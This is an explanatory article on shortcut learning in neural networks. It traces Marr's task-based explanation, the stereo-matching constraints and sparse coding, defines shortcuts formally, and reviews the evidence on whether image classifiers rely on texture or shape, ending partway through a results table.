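# Shortcut learning and the attempt to explain neural networks by the constraints of their task

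## How a task analysis is meant to explain a trained network

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which an artificial neural network learns a rule that scores well on its task but differs from the rule its designers intended. For example, a network trained to label photographs may learn to identify cows by the grass around them if its training photographs mostly showed cows in pasture. Such a network goes wrong when the cow is on a beach. Shortcut learning also matters for theory, because one popular way to explain a network is to start from its task and infer that a network that performs the task well must have learned the facts about the world that make the task possible.

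A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes on a result. The weights, often millions of them, begin at random values. To train the network, people run it on many examples, measure the error of each output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, and the rule is hard to work out from the weights.

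The examples come from a source such as a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. Some combinations of input and label are common in that source, while others are rare or absent. The probability distribution behind these frequencies is the training distribution. Engineers usually set aside some of the examples before training and use them later as a test. A good score on that test shows that the network has done more than memorise the examples it was trained on. It is much weaker evidence about inputs from elsewhere, because the test examples share the peculiarities of their source. If the cows in the training set stand on grass, so do the cows in the test set. Finding out how the network performs under other conditions requires testing it out of distribution (OOD), on examples from a different distribution.

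A task analysis describes what a system must compute and which facts about its environment make that computation possible. These facts, called environmental constraints, are regularities in the physical world or in the available information that a solution can rely on. The intended solution is the decision rule that uses the regularity the analyst had in mind. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fails in conditions where the intended solution would still work.

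### What a system computes, and why

The classic statement of this approach is *Vision* (Marr, 1982), a book on human sight that distinguishes three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information. The top, computational level covers what the device computes and why that computation suits the job. The middle level, representation and algorithm, covers the symbols the device uses and the steps it takes, and the bottom level is the physical hardware. Marr thought neuroscience had neglected the top level. He compared studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers, whose shape makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

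Marr's first illustration is a supermarket cash register, which uses addition rather than multiplication because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, neither does splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr calls it a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition, but the algebraic laws he attaches to them (a zero, commutativity, associativity, inverses) also allow other operations. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four laws and charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. Only the further fact that separate payments add up in the shopper's purse rules it out, and that fact is so familiar that it is easy to leave out of the list. The omission doesn't matter for cash registers, but an analyst who says that a task leaves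 only one solution may also be relying on an unstated constraint.

The philosophers Shagrir and Bechtel complain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that many readers of Marr have kept the "what" but lost the "why". As they read Marr, the "what" is a mathematical function, and the "why" is a fact outside the system that makes this function the right one to compute. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) give an example from the control of eye movements in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. A circuit in the brainstem receives signals about how fast the eye should move and produces signals about where it should point. The circuit integrates, in the sense of calculus, because the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity. A circuit that computed some unrelated function of the same signals would send the eye to the wrong place.

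### Matching the images of two eyes

Marr's most fully worked-out example is stereo vision. The two eyes see the world from slightly different positions, so an object appears at slightly different places in the two images. This difference, called disparity, is large for a finger near the nose and small for a distant tree, and the brain uses it to judge depth. But a visual system can't measure disparity until it has found which spots in the left and right images come from the same spot in the world.

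This is difficult. If each eye sees four identical dots in a row, any dot on the left could belong with any dot on the right, which makes 16 possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, call the other twelve false targets. People see the pairing that puts the dots side by side at about the same distance. Another pairing, which puts them in a line receding from the viewer, fits the two images equally well, but nobody ever sees it. People also do not need to recognise an object first to get the answer right. They succeed even with random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like meaningless speckle to one eye but show shapes at different depths when each eye views its own image.

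The two images alone don't determine which of their items match, so Marr and Poggio drew on two facts about the physical world. The first is that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time. From this they derived a rule of uniqueness, which gives each item in one image at most one partner in the other. The second is that matter holds together in objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. This led to a rule of continuity, which says that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere and jumps only at the edges of objects, which take up a small part of any image. Marr's book adds a rule of compatibility, which allows a match only between items that could have come from the same physical marking.

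The rules look reasonable, but do they pick out the right answer? Marr sketches a proof for the case of a white surface with black dots. Imagine sliding one image over the other, so that each amount of shift stands for one disparity. Let the dots fill a fraction ν of the positions in each image. When the shift is the right one for a given patch of surface, every dot lands on its true partner, and matches appear at a fraction ν of the positions. When the shift is wrong, a match needs two unrelated dots to coincide, and this happens at a fraction of only ν². Over a patch of A positions the comparison is therefore

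Aν correct matches against Aν² accidental ones.

If dots fill 5 per cent of 1,000 positions, about 50 match at the correct shift and two or three at a wrong one. This difference is clear only if the disparity stays nearly constant over a large enough patch, which is what the continuity constraint assumes. The uniqueness constraint then allows the system to keep the matches at the shift that produces the most and discard the conflicting ones. Marr put the necessary dot density at about 2 per cent.

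The proof depends on what the world is like. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world in which all objects have spiky surfaces. Disparity would change abruptly almost everywhere in that world, so a system that looked for smooth solutions would either find none or find one that there was no reason to trust. The brain could perform the same computation, but it would no longer match anything in the world.

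Marr and Poggio also built a network that applies the rules, with weights that they designed and did not train. It has one unit for every possible match. Units that would give the same dot two partners inhibit each other, and neighbouring units with the same disparity excite each other. At each step a unit takes the new value

C′ = σ(E − εI + C₀),

where E counts the active units in its excitatory neighbourhood, I counts those in its inhibitory neighbourhood, ε sets the strength of inhibition, C₀ is the unit's starting value and σ is a threshold that turns the result into on or off. The network starts with all possible matches switched on, false targets included. On one stereogram with half its positions filled it had settled into the correct layered shape after 14 steps.

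Marr later concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain uses a different algorithm. His computational theory did not have to change, because uniqueness and continuity determine which matching a successful system should reach, but not the steps it takes to get there. A task analysis can therefore be right about a system even if every guess about its inner workings is wrong. Marr could still use the theory to find mistakes in other people's networks. One earlier design in effect allowed only one surface in any direction from the viewer, but a person looking into a shallow lake sees both the water's surface and the bottom.

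Marr's proof shows that uniqueness and continuity are *sufficient*, meaning that a matching that obeys them, in a scene with enough detail, is the correct one. To infer that a successful system uses them, one would also have to show that they are *necessary*, and that no other regularity would work. The 16 possible pairs show only that some extra assumption is necessary. Designers of later stereo systems have often preferred to assume continuity along the outlines of objects instead of across whole surfaces. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* treats the choice of matching constraints as a trade-off between effectiveness and flexibility, with a balance that may differ between species and even between situations.

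The assumption that objects are rigid plays a similar role in the perception of motion. Dots on a rotating transparent cylinder, projected onto a screen, look randomly scattered in any single frame, but viewers of the film vividly see a solid shape. Infinitely many arrangements of drifting dots could have produced the same frames. Shimon Ullman, a colleague of Marr's, proved that assuming the object is rigid rules out almost all of them, because three views of four points that do not lie in one plane then determine the points' arrangement in space, up to a reflection in depth. Marr makes this plausible with a rough count of unknowns and measurements. There are 15 unknowns, nine for the positions of three points relative to the fourth and six for the two rotations between views. Each view gives six measurements, so two views give 12, which is too few, and three give 18. Because 18 measurements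 are more than enough, the equations will almost certainly have no solution if the object is not rigid, so the method detectably fails instead of returning a wrong shape.

Marr did not assume that people use every mathematically available constraint. As an observer moves towards a surface, its image expands from the point of impact, which is in principle an excellent guide for steering. But in experiments people could locate this point reliably only just before apparent impact, and flying instructors have to teach their pupils to attend to it. Marr concluded that human vision probably makes little use of it. In *In Defense of the Approach*, the closing chapter of the book, he suspected that people also judge shape from shading by a poorer method than the best available. Task analysis therefore supplied a hypothesis about each visual process, and experiments on perception were needed to test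 whether human vision works that way.

### From designed systems to trained ones

Marr and Poggio built continuity into their stereo network, so nobody had to infer that the network used it. With a trained network, researchers have to infer which regularities it uses, because the engineer supplies a goal and examples, and the network acquires those regularities as it learns to meet the goal.

An early and influential case concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many cells in V1, the so-called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at one place, in one orientation and at one scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether this pattern could follow from the statistics of natural images. Their model describes a small patch of image I as a weighted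 sum of basic patterns φᵢ, with a coefficient aᵢ that states how much of each pattern the patch contains:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

Learning adjusts the patterns so as to minimise a cost with two parts:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first part is the error in reconstructing the patch, so keeping it small preserves the information in the image. The second part penalises descriptions that spread their activity over many coefficients, where λ is the weight of the penalty and σ is a scale for the coefficients. A good code in this sense is sparse, meaning that it describes any one image with a few patterns from a large stock.

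Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns had become small oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and one range of scales. The fit to biology was fair but loose. For instance, the patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Control experiments make the result persuasive as an explanation. When they trained the same algorithm on artificial images made of scattered single pixels, it recovered single pixels, and when they used images made of extended gratings, it recovered gratings. The stripes therefore came from the photographs, in which edges are everywhere, and were not built into the algorithm. The model did not explain some other properties of simple cells, such as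 why some respond to only one direction of motion.

Object recognition is a harder goal, and training networks on it let researchers model later stages of the visual system. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) studied networks whose layers are loosely modelled on the pathway primates use to recognise objects, which runs from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Researchers in this line of work train a network to classify photographs, show the same images to the network and to a monkey, and look for a weighted sum of the units in one layer that reproduces a recorded neuron's response. They then test the prediction on images they didn't use to choose the weights. Yamins and colleagues found that models that were better at categorising objects also tended to be better at predicting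 the responses of IT neurons, although the models had not been trained on neural data.

Later measurements show that the fit can be close. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data*, after correcting for noise in the recordings, a network trained to classify objects predicted V4 best from a middle layer (median correlation 0.95) and IT best from a later layer (median 0.88). Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the resemblance "so did not have to be".

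Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a trained network has the features it does because the task requires them. They picture all possible settings of a network's weights as a landscape whose height is performance. If it has a single peak, all systems that do the task well must resemble each other, so a brain and a network will converge despite their different histories. If it has many scattered peaks, a solution's features depend on where it happened to start. Cao and Yamins take networks' success at predicting neurons as a sign that object recognition is closer to the first case. They also hold that harder tasks generally have fewer and more similar solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. They argue that an accidental match between network and brain would be a kind of miracle, because there are many more ways to get the neurons wrong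 than right. They point to controls that predicted neurons less well: untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to a different brain area, and even an idealised model with perfect knowledge of each object's category.

Constraint-based explanation accounts for a system's features by showing that its task and environment left few other ways to succeed. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) recommend it as a general method in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*. Researchers who want to know why human vision or hearing has some property can train a network on a task that people perform and see whether the property appears. If it does, the demands of the task may explain it.

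The training task clearly matters. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on different tasks, and in most of them V4 corresponded to a deeper layer than V1, as anatomy would suggest. In an untrained network, and in networks trained on edges, jigsaws or vanishing points, the two areas corresponded to the same layer. But a match with the brain does not show which task caused it. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network that learned only to predict upcoming visual input from the recent past, and it also developed responses like those in V1 and several later areas. Sparse coding, object recognition and prediction all lead to something like V1, perhaps because they all start from natural images full of edges. A correlation over one set of images also does not show that the network and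 the neuron would respond alike to other kinds of images.

### The argument in five steps

Cao and Yamins and Kanwisher and colleagues mostly want to explain brains. The same reasoning also applies to the network itself, and there it promises something useful, namely knowledge of what a network relies on without the labour of taking it apart. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A regularity R holds in the environment, and reliable performance of the task there requires using R.
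2. Training selects for performance on the task.
3. The network performs the task well.
4. So the network uses R.
5. So the network will go on performing well in new conditions where R holds.

Suppose that engineers train a network to estimate depth from pairs of photographs, that R is the smoothness of surfaces, and that all the photographs come from cameras on the front of cars. The road runs from the bottom of the frame up to the horizon, so things lower in the frame are usually nearer. A network could do quite well by estimating depth from height in the frame, without matching the two images at all. Tests on more photographs from the same cars would not reveal this. If the engineers instead mounted the cameras on a ceiling, looking down, the network's estimates would be badly wrong, even though surfaces there are just as smooth.

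A shortcut of this sort first undermines step 1. Reliable depth perception in the world at large may require R even if good performance on photographs taken from cars does not. The evidence for step 3 is typically performance on test data from the training distribution, so it shows success only in the narrower setting, where R was optional. Cao and Yamins allow for this when they say that networks trained on somewhat artificial tasks, with databases that people have assembled, should differ from brains to the extent that the tasks differ. How much the tasks differ for a given network remains an open question.

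Step 2 can fail for a separate reason. Training reduces error on the examples through many small adjustments to the weights, and it may not find the rule with the lowest possible error. Even if smoothness gave better estimates on the car photographs, the network might rely on height in the frame because that cue is easier to learn.

If either premise fails, step 4 no longer follows, and step 5 loses its support. Step 5 can also fail on its own. A network might match the two images as intended while height in the frame still biases its estimates. It would be using R but could still make errors under the ceiling camera.

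## What counts as a shortcut

Judging depth by height in the frame works on photographs taken from cars but fails on those from a ceiling camera. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines such shortcuts by sorting decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every rule a network could follow, most of which are useless. A smaller set contains the rules that fit the training examples. Some of those also do well on new examples from the training distribution, and fewer still do well on out-of-distribution tests. A shortcut is a rule that does well on new examples from the training distribution but fails out-of-distribution tests, while the intended solution does well on both.

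Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with images that each show a white star or a white moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails, because moons have white pixels too. At least three rules work on these images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. They trained a simple three-layer network on the images, and it learned to classify by location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once location no longer indicated shape.

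The training images could not show that people wanted the network to sort by shape, but they did not force it to use location either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Whether a shortcut is detected also depends on the test. Varying the size of the shapes would expose a network that counts pixels, but a network that goes by location would pass as long as the stars and moons stayed in their usual corners.

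### Two exact definitions

Let c be the core feature, which is the property of the input that the intended solution uses. Let s be the shortcut feature and y the label. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, who call s the spurious feature, set two conditions:

P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c) during training,

P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) in deployment.

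During training, the feature s provides information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but it no longer does once the network is in use. A network has learned a shortcut if its predictions rely on s.

Suppose the images are so blurred that ten of every 100 shapes that look like stars are actually moons. In the training images, a network can identify those ten by location, because they are in the moons' corners. If stars and moons appear in random corners after deployment, location no longer helps, and the network can use only the blurred outline.

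When the images are sharp, the outline alone determines the label, so location adds no information and the inequality does not hold. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes the original stars and moons. One fix is to require only that s be associated with the label in training, whether or not it adds information to c. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper about robots that follow instructions in words, uses a condition of this kind. If each instruction usually comes with its own irrelevant visual cue during training, a robot may learn to act on the cue and ignore the words, even though the words already specify the task. The two situations have different causes, because the best possible rule for the training data uses s when it adds information but does not need s when it is redundant.

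Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, instead define a shortcut by comparing two features in a particular network. Call the features α and β. Take pairs of inputs that differ in α but agree in β, and calculate

S(α) = (share of pairs that get the same answer) − (share of pairs that have the same true label).

S(β) is the same quantity for pairs that differ in β but agree in α. For this network, α is a shortcut relative to β if S(α) < S(β), and the size of the bias is (S(β) − S(α))/2.

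In the toy example, let α be location and β be shape. Two stars, one in a star corner and one in a moon corner, have the same label, but the network gives them different answers, so S(α) = 0 − 1 = −1. A star and a moon that are both in star corners have different labels but get the same answer, so S(β) = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the highest possible value. For a network that goes by shape, both scores are 0 and so is the bias. This definition works for sharp images, but applying it requires additional images in which location and shape conflict, because every star in the training set is in a star corner and every moon is in a moon corner.

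Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that matches the true labels exactly, and prove that it can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. They also prove that if a core feature exists and a network gets some but not all answers right, there is always some shortcut feature. This second result is too broad, because the network's own output meets their definition of a feature, since it has one value for each class. Suppose a network sorts stars from moons by shape but mislabels a scattered 2 per cent of the images. Two stars with different outputs get different answers by definition, and a star and a moon with the same output get the same answer. The output is therefore a shortcut relative to shape, with a bias of 1, although the network has not picked up any misleading cue. A usable definition has to limit features to properties that someone can identify without consulting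 the network's answers.

### Other ways of going wrong

When a network relies on a shortcut, an observer can predict which inputs it will get wrong and what wrong answer it will give, which isn't possible with random errors. For example, it will label a moon in a star corner as a star. The robot experiments in *When Listening Becomes Easier* use this predictability by pairing each instruction with the cue for another task and counting how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue. A robot that attempts the right task but drops the object has failed without taking the shortcut.

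A network that relies on a shortcut passes the usual test on new examples, whereas an overfitted network fails it because it relies on accidents of its particular training examples. More images of stars and moons from the same source would not have helped, because they would have had the same arrangement.

Shortcuts are more closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes, usually invisible to people, that cause a network to give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked whether such changes exploit quirks of a network or patterns that do predict the label. They altered each training image very slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole dataset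 seemed mislabelled, yet a new network trained on it did well on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The patterns that people cannot see do correlate with the labels in ordinary photographs, so a network that uses them is not overfitting. These patterns work on the training distribution but fail on altered images that people still recognise easily, which fits the definition of a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other adversarial examples do not come from predictive patterns, and Geirhos and colleagues also claim that shortcuts are only part of the explanation. An adversarial example is an input, whereas a shortcut is a rule that a network can follow even when nobody has altered its images.

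A rule can also be unintended without being a shortcut. Researchers often compare shortcut learning to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the reverse case. A network trained on a vast and poorly understood body of data might come to use features for which humans have no concept, and these features might hold up well on new data. An analyst who inferred from the task that the network had learned the intended solution would then be wrong, even though the network had not failed. Boge worries that scientists could end up predicting more than they understand.

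### Rats, frogs and blurred objects

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by seeing small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact telling the paints apart by smell, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. The story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about rats.

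Whether smell was a shortcut depends on what the experimenter wanted to find out. In a study of colour vision it was, because the rats' success gave no evidence that they could see colour. For the rats, smell was a perfectly good way to get through the maze. An experimenter who wanted to know whether rats can remember a route might have used the same rats and the same maze without caring which sense they relied on.

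No experimenter sets the frog's task. Marr held that a frog detects small, moving, dark spots of about the right size, rather than flies themselves. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and will leap at any moving object the size of an insect or worm. This rule keeps the frog alive in a pond, where small moving things are often edible, but it fails in a laboratory in the way a network fails on an out-of-distribution test.

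Evolution might supply the intended solution in place of an analyst. Philosophers have debated whether it can for decades, in trying to work out what a frog's brain represents. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the debate. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake if it represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which description is correct, because snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things wherever the two always occur together.

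The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and also make noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so their function is to pump. The frog is a harder case because both properties of its prey contributed, since the frog responded to the movement and benefited from the food. Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutrition, so evolution cannot have selected it for responding to nutrition. On her view, it represents something small, dark and moving.

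Fodor's problem also applies to the stars and moons. Training rewards correct answers, so when shape and location always go together, it rewards both rules equally. Neander's approach would describe the network by what it responds to, which is location. But on that description, the network makes no mistake when it is shown a moon in a corner where stars appeared in training, because it has correctly detected the corner. Knowing what a system responds to does not settle what it ought to respond to. That depends on a separate purpose, such as the frog's need for food or the engineer's wish to sort shapes.

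People also use cues that are not part of the object. Someone who sees a blurred lump beside a keyboard will probably take it for a computer mouse, and would be wrong if it were a bar of soap. Under Tanaka and colleagues' conditions, the keyboard is a shortcut feature only if the setting stops being informative in deployment. The setting stays informative in ordinary offices, so using the keyboard as a cue there is good judgement, but the same habit would count as a shortcut in an experiment that puts objects in random places. Even in that experiment, the blurred soap would be a poor example of shortcut failure, because its outline is too unclear to recognise by shape. A sharp image of the soap beside the keyboard would be a better test. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings but depend on those surroundings much less than networks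 do. People can therefore use context as one cue among several and still recognise an object by its shape when the shape is clear.

### A property of the network or a relation

There is a good case for treating a shortcut as a property of the network. Whether a network responds to location depends on its weights, and anyone can test this by moving a star to another corner, whatever they think the network is for. Shortcuts can also be traced to layers within a network, which suggests that they don't exist only in the analyst's mind. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data to measure how individual layers contribute to the loss of accuracy. The whole network contributes, with shallow layers mostly encoding the shortcut feature and deep layers mostly losing the core feature.

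Tanaka and colleagues describe a case in which we can tell that a feature is irrelevant without relying on intuition. They train models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of values unevenly, without changing the order, does not affect what they do. But it changes many of the numbers that the prediction model receives. On the original problems, a model given all these numbers had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction. On stretched versions of the same problems, its R² was 0.23, although the right answers had not changed. A model given only the numbers that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both. Part of the first model's success therefore came from information that the algorithms do not use.

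One argument for treating a shortcut as a relation is that the same feature can be a shortcut for one purpose and not for another, even when the network and the data stay the same. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines relevant features as those that solve the task in the intended way, and gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is a shortcut feature if the aim is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. It is the core feature if the aim is to classify by habitat, and the bird's appearance is then the misleading cue. A change of purpose could also reverse the results of the layer-by-layer measurements, because they depend on someone's decision about which training data were clean.

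Replacing intention with causation, so that a shortcut is any reliance on a cue that does not cause the outcome, could class dependable cues as shortcuts. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the brightness of the night and the height of the tide, which go together because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, yet brightness could be a dependable guide to the tide. A definition used in medicine, which *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* attributes to Bellamy and colleagues, avoids this problem by counting a predictor as a shortcut if it is associated with the outcome and specific to one site, like a hospital's watermark on a heart trace. This works well when the plan is to use a model in other hospitals, but it gives no reason to reject the watermark if the model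 will be used only in the first one.

Researchers' own usage also varies. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded the objections to them in each. The most common, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task (in 104 papers), that it was harmful (80) and that a person would not use it (53), with some papers giving more than one reason. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang also note that papers rarely specify which new data are meant. Every rule fails on some distribution, because any correlation can be reversed, so if one such failure were enough to make a rule a shortcut, even the intended rule would be one.

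It is better to say that reliance on a feature is a property of the network, and that whether this reliance counts as a shortcut also depends on the intended solution and the test conditions. This is true even in the optimisation case. Stretching a problem does not affect the algorithms, but the model's reliance on scale matters only to someone who expects to meet stretched problems, and it improved predictions on the original ones. Geirhos and colleagues accept the dependence on intention when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

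Once an analyst has specified the intended solution and the conditions under which it should work, experiments can show that a network has taken a shortcut, even if the analyst expected otherwise. The analyst has to specify those conditions before seeing the results. Otherwise, an analyst who claims that a network uses the smoothness of surfaces can dismiss any failure as outside the intended range. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution. Testing a network on white noise after training it on photographs changes the distribution, but there is no right answer.

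## Image classifiers that use texture, background and hospital markings

The best-known evidence of shortcut learning comes from networks that classify images. Someone analysing the task would expect a good network to recognise objects by their shape and in any setting, and to diagnose a disease from diseased tissue. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that networks could do well on ordinary tests without meeting these expectations. The findings about backgrounds and hospital markings have mostly held up. The findings about shape are harder to interpret, because critics have questioned both the original test and the conclusions people drew from it.

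### Shape against texture

Cats have much the same shape whatever the colour of their coats, and people can recognise one from a few drawn lines. Many researchers assumed that networks also relied on shape. They thought that early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the final layers recognise a car from its parts.

ImageNet, the standard training set of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, did not clearly require networks to use the shapes of whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) point to BagNets, networks that process a photograph only in small windows and cannot use the spatial relations between distant parts. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, which can show a patch of fur but not the outline of a cat, a BagNet had the right category among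 its five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network without this restriction, reached 92.9 per cent.

To find out which cue networks follow, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture disagree. They took photographs of objects and of textures from 16 categories, and kept only those that four well-known networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither cue. The score, now usually called shape bias, is

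shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

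Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The BagNet with the smallest windows could not learn the new task. Its five best guesses included the right answer 10.0 per cent of the time, against 79.0 per cent for ResNet-50. The preference for texture therefore came from the photographs and not from the design of the network. The first premise of the five-step argument was false for ImageNet, because good performance there did not require the regularity the analyst had in mind.

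The network trained on paintings also did fairly well on ordinary photographs (82.6 per cent by the same measure), whereas the one trained on photographs did badly on paintings (16.4 per cent). This is an uneven test of whether shape is the better cue, because Geirhos and colleagues started the training on paintings from weights already trained on ordinary photographs.

### Whole shapes and local contours

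Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, argued that networks use local shape, such as the curve of a cup's handle, but not global shape, such as the arrangement of a whole animal. They first tested the network VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in the dimples of a golf ball. Its first choice matched the shape for five of them and the texture for four.

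*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, says that the networks in this experiment classified by texture. The original results are less clear. VGG-19 gave the texture's category a higher probability than the shape's for 23 of the 40 images. The shape's category had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only three of the 20 animals. Most of the network's first choices matched neither the shape nor the texture.

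VGG-19's first guess was also wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. These failures are weak evidence on their own, because the figurines and drawings look very unlike the training photographs. A network may also contain usable information about shape that other cues override, a related difficulty that Baker and colleagues called the latency problem. Plain black silhouettes remove many of the competing cues, and VGG-19's top five guesses included the right category for half of them.

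Baker and colleagues next tested what VGG-19 was using in the silhouettes it recognised. They took six of these, two from the earlier set and four new ones, and rearranged their parts, which kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall form. VGG-19 still had the right category among its top five guesses for five of the six. Ten students, given a second to look, could name only 23 per cent of the scrambled objects, compared with 97 per cent of intact ones. When the researchers instead kept the overall form but made the edges jagged, people had no difficulty but the network failed.

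This is good evidence that VGG-19 relied more on local contours than people do. But six silhouettes are too few to support the conclusion that such networks have "no access" to overall shape. Scrambling also had some effect on the network, which on average assigned the correct category 2.26 times as much probability when the object was intact as when it was scrambled.

### What the cue-conflict test measures

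Shape bias measures which cue a network prefers when shape and texture disagree, and it counts only the answers that match one of them. A low score therefore does not show that a network cannot use shape, though it is often taken to. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two networks. One names the shape in 80 per cent of images and the texture in 20 per cent, and the other names the shape in 8 per cent and the texture in 2 per cent. They have the same shape bias, though the first is far better at using both cues.

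The example is realistic. When Kim and colleagues let networks trained on ImageNet choose among all 1,000 categories, the answers matched the shape in 4 per cent of the original cue-conflict images, the texture in 21 per cent, and neither in the rest. People also had trouble with the images. Their agreement about which texture an image contained was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

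Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections to the original experiment. Style transfer carries over colours and bits of contour along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

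Direct evidence supports the objection about the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that keeps the texture only on the object. This change raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures would have. Their weights had not changed, so the higher scores could not mean that they had become better at recognising shapes.

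Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy is left. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. They reduce texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to grey. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP, in the last row, is a model trained to match images with captions.

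| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

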